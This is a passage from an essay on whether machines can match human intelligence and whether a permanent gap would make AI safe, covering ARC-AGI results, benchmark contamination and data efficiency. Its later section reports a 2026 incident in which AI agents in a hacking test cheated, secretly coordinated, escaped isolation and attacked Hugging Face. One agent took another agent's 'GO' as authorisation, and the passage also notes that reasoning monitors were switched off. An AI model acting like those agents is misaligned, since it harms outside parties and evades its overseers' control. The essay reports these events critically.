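3. Does nature contain an example? If it does, no law forbids the thing, although engineers may still be unable to make it. The lack of an example means little, since nature doesn't contain radios either.
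4. Is there a known route, or only a picture of the result? A route has steps that people can test separately. By 1920 the engineer Robert Goddard had estimated how heavy a rocket would have to be to reach the moon, whereas Méliès had only a painted cannon.
5. What observation would refute the claim? If its defenders can't name one, no experiment will settle the dispute.

The table applies them to the five kinds of argument for a gap and to the claim that machines can match people. For the arguments, the column on known routes covers ways past the supposed obstacle.

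| Claim | Proof that fits? | Rules out too much? | Example in nature? | Known route? | What would refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence needs an unobtainable master algorithm | The theorem is sound, but it averages over all possible problems | Yes, human intelligence too, unless people are exempt | Brains, unless they receive outside information | Partial: programs that choose or learn methods | A robot with the range of skills Dembski lists |
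| Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines | The theorem is sound, but nobody has shown that people know they are consistent | No | Brains, but Penrose denies that they are computable | Allow the machine to make mistakes | For Penrose, a computer simulation that reasons as a brain does; for Lucas, nothing obvious |
| Minds are too complex to model | No | Yes, if coping with novelty needs a full model, because people have none | Brains, which evolved without a model | Partial: train a system and test it | A machine that copes with new situations as well as people do |
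| A human-like mind can't be learned in practice | There is a proof, but about arbitrary data | Yes, sorting photographs | Children learn from examples | Partial: preferences suited to human data | A learned system that matches whole human capacities |
| Machines lack body, life or meaning | No | Some versions do, such as the claim that programs can't find unplanned uses | Only living things | For performance, partial; for understanding, unknown | For performance, success at unfamiliar tasks; for Searle, no behaviour |
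| Machines can match people | No | It rules nothing out, but appeals to past mistakes would also support perpetual motion | Brains, which aren't digital computers | Several partial routes, none complete | A proof of a barrier that fits real machines |

The arguments from a master algorithm and from learning do worst on these tests, because their mathematics would also rule out things that already happen. The tests can't settle whether a machine that behaved like a person would understand anything, since both sides predict the same behaviour. They also can't settle whether brains use non-computable physics, which requires experiments on brains.

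Landgrebe and Smith's claim is difficult for a different reason. Neither it nor the opposite claim, that somebody will eventually find a good enough method, has been proved. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, argues that physicists can never decide whether they have reached a fundamental limit or only a hard problem. AI researchers are in much the same position as long as machines lag behind people at something.

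People who expect machines to catch up should also be able to say what would change their minds. If neuroscientists built increasingly accurate computer models of neurons, and the models kept failing in the same way to behave like living tissue, that would be evidence for something like Penrose's view. A missed deadline for matching human intelligence wouldn't be enough.

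## What the machines of 2026 show about the gap

Chess was a misleading test of intelligence because a program could win by calculation alone. In 2019 Chollet published a benchmark that he hoped would be harder to beat this way. Its puzzles are easy for people, and each has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little with new puzzles. The ARC Prize foundation now maintains three versions, ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

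### Puzzles and games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed green loop with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles in 2024. That December, a preview of the company's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power.

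The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. For example, a key might pair colours with numbers of holes, and the solver has to count the holes in each shape to colour it. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), untrained people could solve all the puzzles, while the best entry in that year's competition solved 24%. The best score by a commercial model rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

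ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions, so players have to discover what each control does and what counts as winning. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The score also depends on how many actions players need, so those who try everything score poorly. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

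People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the best model at the benchmark's launch scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 attempts by two leading models from that spring, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and found that they kept making the same three kinds of error. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

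### Why one model has two scores

A language model only turns an input into an output. To play a game, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it the screen, passes its moves to the game, and determines how much of the past its input includes. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it has kept. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older material when the conversation gets long. The difference is roughly that between playing a game with your memory intact and playing it with only a notebook because you lose your memory after every move.

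ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Most of its lost points therefore seem to come from losing track of what it had worked out rather than an inability to work out the games.

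OpenAI had found the same problem earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first with the official harness.

The standard score is the right one for comparing companies' models. In September, many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The adapter score is at least as relevant to whether a machine can do what people do in these games, because people also remember their own reasoning while they play.

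The scores have risen since then. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the standard harness. A newer Astra scored 70.3% with that harness and 100% with the adapter.

Before the launch, the foundation had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The players were members of the public, not expert gamers, but the benchmark was meant to test what ordinary people can do.

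These results count against Dembski, who wrote that AI would need a revolution before machines could learn novel tasks they weren't explicitly programmed for. Astra learned unfamiliar games by exploring them, and invented a shorthand for recording their rules. But the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

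The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A defender of a permanent gap could say that people will always be able to write another test that machines fail. So far, each test has lasted less time than the one before. A model passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 after five years, on ARC-AGI-2 after at most sixteen months, and on ARC-AGI-3 after less than six months if the adapter counts. If the gap is permanent, some future version should stay unbeaten.

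### Could the models have seen the answers?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores often reflect contamination, in which test questions or answers get into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The staff also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

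These faults distort the scores in opposite directions. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is. Many of the flawed problems, however, had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that they were too high overall.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built to resist contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on Pro when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70% on Verified. Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith point out. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 55.6% on Pro for GPT-5.2, so most of the initial shortfall was not a fixed limit. However, contamination can also inflate companies' own figures on public problems.

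Their broader point is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. A company that does this can climb the ranking without improving its models much.

Hidden tests are the best answer to this criticism. The puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 competition are secret, so memorised answers can't explain a high score. Programs also have no internet access, so they can't look anything up or send the puzzles to a company. In 2026 four teams passed 85%. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with open-source AI, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

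Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail tests on new material that was absent from their training. They could reply that the secret puzzles have the same format as the public ones, so competitors can train on thousands of similar puzzles. This objection is reasonable, since the result doesn't show how a program would cope with a new kind of problem. But they would be conceding that programs can solve new problems of a familiar kind, which people also find easier than problems of an unfamiliar kind.

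### The Tower of Hanoi

Landgrebe and Smith's other evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

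The models did well on puzzles up to a certain size and then failed completely. Near that size they also began to reason less, although they had room to reason more. Giving them the algorithm for solving a puzzle hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

Alex Lawsen replied within days that the longest answers would not fit into the models' output limits. He also noticed that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models had lost points for not solving them. When he asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, they wrote a correct one.

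A Spanish team repeated the experiments with these objections in mind. The models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers left out the impossible ones. But the models still had trouble at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they worked in shorter stages. The Apple team had therefore found a real weakness in the models of early 2025 but exaggerated it. People also make mistakes in long, repetitive calculations, and use paper or a computer to avoid them.

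### Where machines still lag

A machine that passes a test refutes the claim that no machine ever will, but failing one can't show that a gap is permanent. A weakness that stayed the same size while machines improved at everything else would be stronger evidence of a permanent gap, so it matters whether the remaining gaps are shrinking.

Reliability is one part of the gap. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks can measure.

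The horizon is much shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours for a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes for 80%. An employer who can't easily check the work would care more about the shorter figure.

Long tasks are hard partly because small errors add up. Suppose a task has twenty steps and a model never notices its mistakes. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes the whole task 54% of the time. At 99%, that rises to 82%. A modest improvement on each step can therefore greatly increase the length of tasks a model can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?", estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, doubles about every four months.

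Machines are similarly uneven at office work on a computer. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the best score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is 53.9%. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. A program can test code as it writes it, which may be why machines have improved faster at writing software than at other office work.

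Models also have trouble judging the value of their own ideas. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biological research, such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Most people who used it in these trials said they couldn't have completed the task in time without it, but no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

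LLMs are also weak at learning on the job. A new employee improves over months, but an LLM's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes or stored conversations. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, which wouldn't teach anyone to play well.

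ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence that better memory can help. OpenAI's adapter produced gains, and Faisal reports that the competition's best-paper prize went to a method that lets a model search a complete record of what it has seen and done. But a game takes hours at most, and nobody has shown that such records can replace a year's experience in a job.

### Hands and roads

Robots still can't do most of the skills on Dembski's list, which includes plumbing and electrical work, but they have recently improved a great deal. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, and that Fable 5.2, released a few months later, scored 64.9%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that the newer model can control physical robots in tasks it was never explicitly trained for. The demonstrations include unscrewing a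 bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube.

Real factories are a harder test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a robot, but it still means one failure in every 25 attempts. A production line is also far more orderly than the space under a kitchen sink.

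Dembski warns that engineers may adapt the world to suit machines instead of improving the machines. When Tesla's software kept failing on a difficult stretch of road in Los Angeles, the company had lane markings painted there. Dembski's colleague Robert Marks calls a road adapted in this way a "virtual railroad". Dembski has a point, because a car that needs special markings doesn't match a driver who can manage without them. But people also rely on an environment built to suit them, and most drivers would do worse without markings, signs and traffic lights. A fair comparison would test the car and the driver on the same unfamiliar roads.

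### Learning from less

Dembski's best evidence for a difference between people and machines is how much data machines need. He imagines a child who hears 200 words a minute, day and night, for ten years:

200 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 10 ≈ 1 billion words.

He knows this is far too high, since children sleep and the people around them are often silent. Even so, the estimates he found for GPT-4's training data were at least hundreds of billions of words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, so Llama 3 was trained on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a thirteen-year-old has heard.

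Children also learn from what they see. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁵ bytes of data, about fifty times the amount of text used to train the largest LLMs of 2024. This comparison is of limited help because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak too. Evolution may explain more of the difference, since it has given children preferences that suit the world they are born into.

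The BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Competitors train their models on at most 100 million words. The organisers reported that the first year's winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words in tests mostly of grammar and sentence comprehension. However, the BabyLM models can't hold a good conversation, and the early winners were trained on the same text hundreds of times. The 2025 rules allowed only ten passes through the text.

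Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used even less, training a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one small child. When the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball", it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had learned some words from a tiny part of one child's experience, but a toddler does much better.

The ARC puzzles test data efficiency without language. CompressARC, which won an ARC Prize award in 2025, learns only from a single puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. It solved 20% to 34% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on the set, and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on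 ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 another small network trained from scratch had scored 35.69% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The sets of puzzles differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

Machines still need more data than people do to learn. Of the remaining gaps, this one shows the least sign of closing in the leading models, which developers have improved mostly by using more data and computing power. Needing more data doesn't in itself make a trained machine less capable. A machine that has read a million medical cases may diagnose as well as a doctor who has seen ten thousand. The gap affects performance when there is little to learn from, as in a rare trade or a company's unwritten habits.

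### Which tasks count?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it makes no sense to call a machine generally intelligent without specifying the tasks. He defines its generality as its average performance over them:

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)].

Here A is the machine, B is its budget of time, memory and other resources, and Π is how well the machine does on a task τ. The distribution μ determines how often each task comes up.

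Suppose a machine scores 95% on familiar tasks and 20% on unfamiliar ones. If one task in ten is unfamiliar, its average is 87.5%. If four in ten are unfamiliar, its average is 65%. If the pass mark for AGI is 80%, the machine qualifies in the first case but not in the second.

Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a machine no longer count as an AGI. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. If only 1% of the tasks change, the average can change by at most one percentage point, so only a borderline machine would lose its status. But if every task changes slightly, the average can fall sharply, as GPT-4's accuracy did when researchers swapped the knights and bishops.

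Like Chollet and Yampolskiy, Majumdar adds that people aren't general in any formal sense either. His argument therefore applies equally to the permanent-gap thesis. Anyone who says that machines will never match people has to specify the tasks, and the natural choice is the tasks people manage at work and in daily life.

Expert forecasts also depend on the definition. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the forecast gave an even chance by 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks.

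The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, described in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", defined AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050. The other 20% covers arrival after 2100 and continuing disagreement, as well as AGI never arriving.

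Few surveys offer "never" as an answer. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of those polled said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts by what year a machine would have a 50% chance, and a 90% chance, of doing most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only 4% answered "never" for the 50% chance, but 16.5% did for the 90% chance. The two polls differed too much in their questions and samples to show whether opinion had changed.

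Many experts doubt that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence but don't believe the gap is permanent. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence", September 2026). He left Meta to start a company that builds models of how the physical world behaves, because he thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence that way.

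## Whether a permanent gap would make advanced AI safe

Dembski hopes for a gap so deep that we can "safely set aside the worry that machines will supplant us". Landgrebe and Smith gave the first edition of their book the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and in the foreword they tell readers to relax. Their argument concerns the Singularity, a supposed point after which AI develops beyond anyone's control:

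1. The Singularity requires an AI that can build a machine more intelligent than itself.
2. At least at first, this AI would need people's help, so it would have to persuade them.
3. Only an AGI could do that.
4. AGI is impossible, so the Singularity is impossible too.

Step 3 is doubtful. AI companies already want better models and use their existing ones to help build them, so a machine might get this help without having to persuade anyone. Even if the argument is sound, it rules out only one kind of disaster. Concluding from it that we have nothing to fear requires the unstated premise that only a machine with at least human general intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

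Landgrebe and Smith quote two people who reject this premise. The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the more plausible dangers come from software that isn't smart enough to avoid damaging human institutions. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the threats to freedom come from how societies choose to use technology. "Without fear" is therefore best read as "without fear of machine rulers".

### Does a machine have to be our equal?

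A virus has no intelligence, but a pandemic can kill millions of people. The premise is more plausible if it concerns only machines that take control, because taking control seems to require planning and persuasion.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses chimpanzees to show that one species can dominate another without being better at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits, but they survive only because we let them. Russell was answering the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

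The example shows that a machine could be worse than people at some things and still gain power over them. But humans dominate chimpanzees through language, planning and cooperation in large groups, and Landgrebe and Smith think machines will never master human language or social life. How much a permanent gap would protect people therefore depends on which abilities it affects, and a gap in plumbing skill, for example, would give no protection.

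A gap in understanding wouldn't protect anyone either. If Searle is right, a machine could do everything people do without understanding any of it, and it could cause as much damage as a machine that did understand.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to carry out a task. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and intended to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another. An independent investigation by METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

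OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to pass the test. They weren't trying to seize power. Before the incident, the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and most of the tasks that the agents discussed were among these. The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

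Some agents declined to take part and described the hacking as unethical. Another noted that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent took this as authorisation and continued.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* says the agent was far faster than a human security expert but no more intelligent. The agents clearly had worse judgement than a competent employee, who would know that a colleague can't authorise a burglary. This made them more dangerous, so a machine that falls short of people isn't automatically safer.

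In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the rating means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model can reach this level without general intelligence. OpenAI plans both for criminals using the model and for the model taking harmful actions nobody authorised.

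More capable models don't always behave worse. In a simulation based on the hardest tasks from the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI's own results from one artificial test are only weak evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere.

### A failure by people

Many critics think the story of machines breaking free is misleading. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, writes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". She thinks OpenAI's account of the incident also served to advertise its models' power. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, the former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices and denies that the models have autonomy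 or intent.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI" and blaming a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Much of the evidence supports the critics. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test, and it wasn't running the monitors that check its models' written reasoning. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

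But careless supervision doesn't explain the agents' behavior. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate forms of cheating. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that another agent escaped during a training run on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company allegedly detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. No court has tested these claims.

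Machines came nowhere near supplanting humanity, as the critics say, but that doesn't support Dembski's conclusion that we have no reason to feel threatened. If machines that still lag behind people can do this much harm when a company is careless, a permanent gap won't make them safe.

### Which risks would remain

| Risk | Would a permanent performance gap reduce it? |
|---|---|
| A superior machine takes control for good | Yes, if machines always lag at the abilities this requires, such as long-term planning and persuasion |
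| People misuse AI, for example to attack hospitals' computers | Very little, because the attacker can supply whatever judgement the machine lacks |
| Accidents | Partly. A weaker machine may do less damage, but poor judgement also causes accidents |
| A few companies or governments gain too much power | Very little. A machine that is better than people at only some jobs can still make its owner powerful |

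People who don't expect machines to take over can still favour precautions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. But they also recommend audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. They oppose trying to keep AI in a few trusted hands, because that would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those few not to fail.

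### Betting against human ingenuity

Russell argues that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity". He was responding to a report by AI100, a long-term study of AI, which said without giving reasons that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. In his book he draws the same lesson from Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. Human Journey's *Human Compatible* quotes Russell as calling such a bet "foolhardy".

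He also rejects the reply that human-level AI is too far off to worry about. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare, because we couldn't say in advance how long the preparations would take.

Betting against ingenuity is sometimes reasonable. The French Academy rejected perpetual motion in 1775 and has so far been right. Such a bet depends on how good the argument for impossibility is, and Landgrebe and Smith, unlike the AI100 report, offer one. Russell is more convincing about what we stand to lose. A mistake by the Academy would have delayed cheap energy, whereas wrongly assuming that machines can never catch up may leave people unprepared for machines they can't control. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports Russell's more recent warning that the race between AI companies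 could risk human extinction.

### The costs of expecting machines to match us

Wrongly believing that machines match people, or soon will, can also do harm. Someone may trust a chatbot too much if they think it understands them as well as a doctor or a friend would. At least eight American states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while pretending to be compassionate, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

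The same mistake can waste money and distort policy. Landgrebe and Smith warn that if they are right, a significant part of the spending on AI may be "money down the drain". Klonick worries that lawmakers who imagine an unstoppable machine will pass the wrong laws and then find them hard to replace, as happened with the rules that led to cookie notices on websites. The day after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits and clear liability for harm to outsiders.

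Her proposals make sense whether or not the gap is permanent. But she overstates how much they differ from the bill, which would also require companies to report incidents. A kill switch is also useful for machines that aren't all-powerful. If California's account of September 20 is correct, OpenAI needed a faster way to stop an ordinary training run.

Dembski thinks the only real danger is that we will come to believe we are machines and so "denigrate our own humanity". But that belief implies we are worth less only if a person's worth depends on abilities that no machine has, which would be a poor basis for human dignity. Kasparov was worth no less after Deep Blue beat him, and a newborn baby matters more than any chess program. Dembski could still be right about the consequences, because employers or governments that came to see people as inferior machines might treat them badly.

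### How sure would you have to be?

Since both mistakes have costs, whether to take precautions depends partly on how confident you are that the gap is permanent. This example uses invented numbers:

- If machines can catch up with people, there is a 5% chance that they will cause a catastrophe.
- The catastrophe would cost 10,000 units.
- A set of precautions would prevent one in five such catastrophes.
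- The precautions cost 10 units, including the benefits they delay and any harm they do.
- If the gap is permanent, this catastrophe can't happen.

If machines can catch up, the precautions save 5% × 1/5 × 10,000 = 100 units on average. Let *p* be the probability that the gap is permanent. The precautions are then worth their cost if

100 × (1 − *p*) > 10,

which means that *p* must be below 90%. You would have to be more than 90% sure of a permanent gap before you could reasonably do without them. Other assumptions give very different thresholds.

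| Invented assumptions | Precautions are worth their cost if your confidence in the gap is |
|---|---|
| As above | Below 90% |
| Precautions cost 60 units | Below 40% |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1% | Below 50% |
| Precautions also prevent 4 units of misuse and accidents, gap or no gap | Below 94% |
| Precautions also prevent 12 units of misuse and accidents, gap or no gap | At any level, even 100% |

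In 2018 Dembski claimed only that machines were unlikely ever to match us. Someone who took that to mean an 80% chance that they never will would still want the precautions in the first row. Landgrebe and Smith are much more confident, so they could consistently reject expensive measures, such as halting research. But they would have no reason to reject better monitoring if it prevented enough ordinary break-ins to pay for itself.

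Nobody has measured the chance of catastrophe. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts it "close to zero", even though his own company suffered a break-in in July. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out that this is a personal judgement, and that studying incidents like the break-in doesn't show how likely future catastrophes are. If Delangue is right, precautions must be justified almost entirely by the misuse and accidents they prevent.

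The calculation can also favor too much precaution. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 10 million units instead of 10,000, the threshold in the first row rises to 99.99%, and a large enough loss would justify almost any precaution. Precautions can themselves do serious harm, for instance by concentrating power, so each one's effects need examining even when the guessed loss is enormous.
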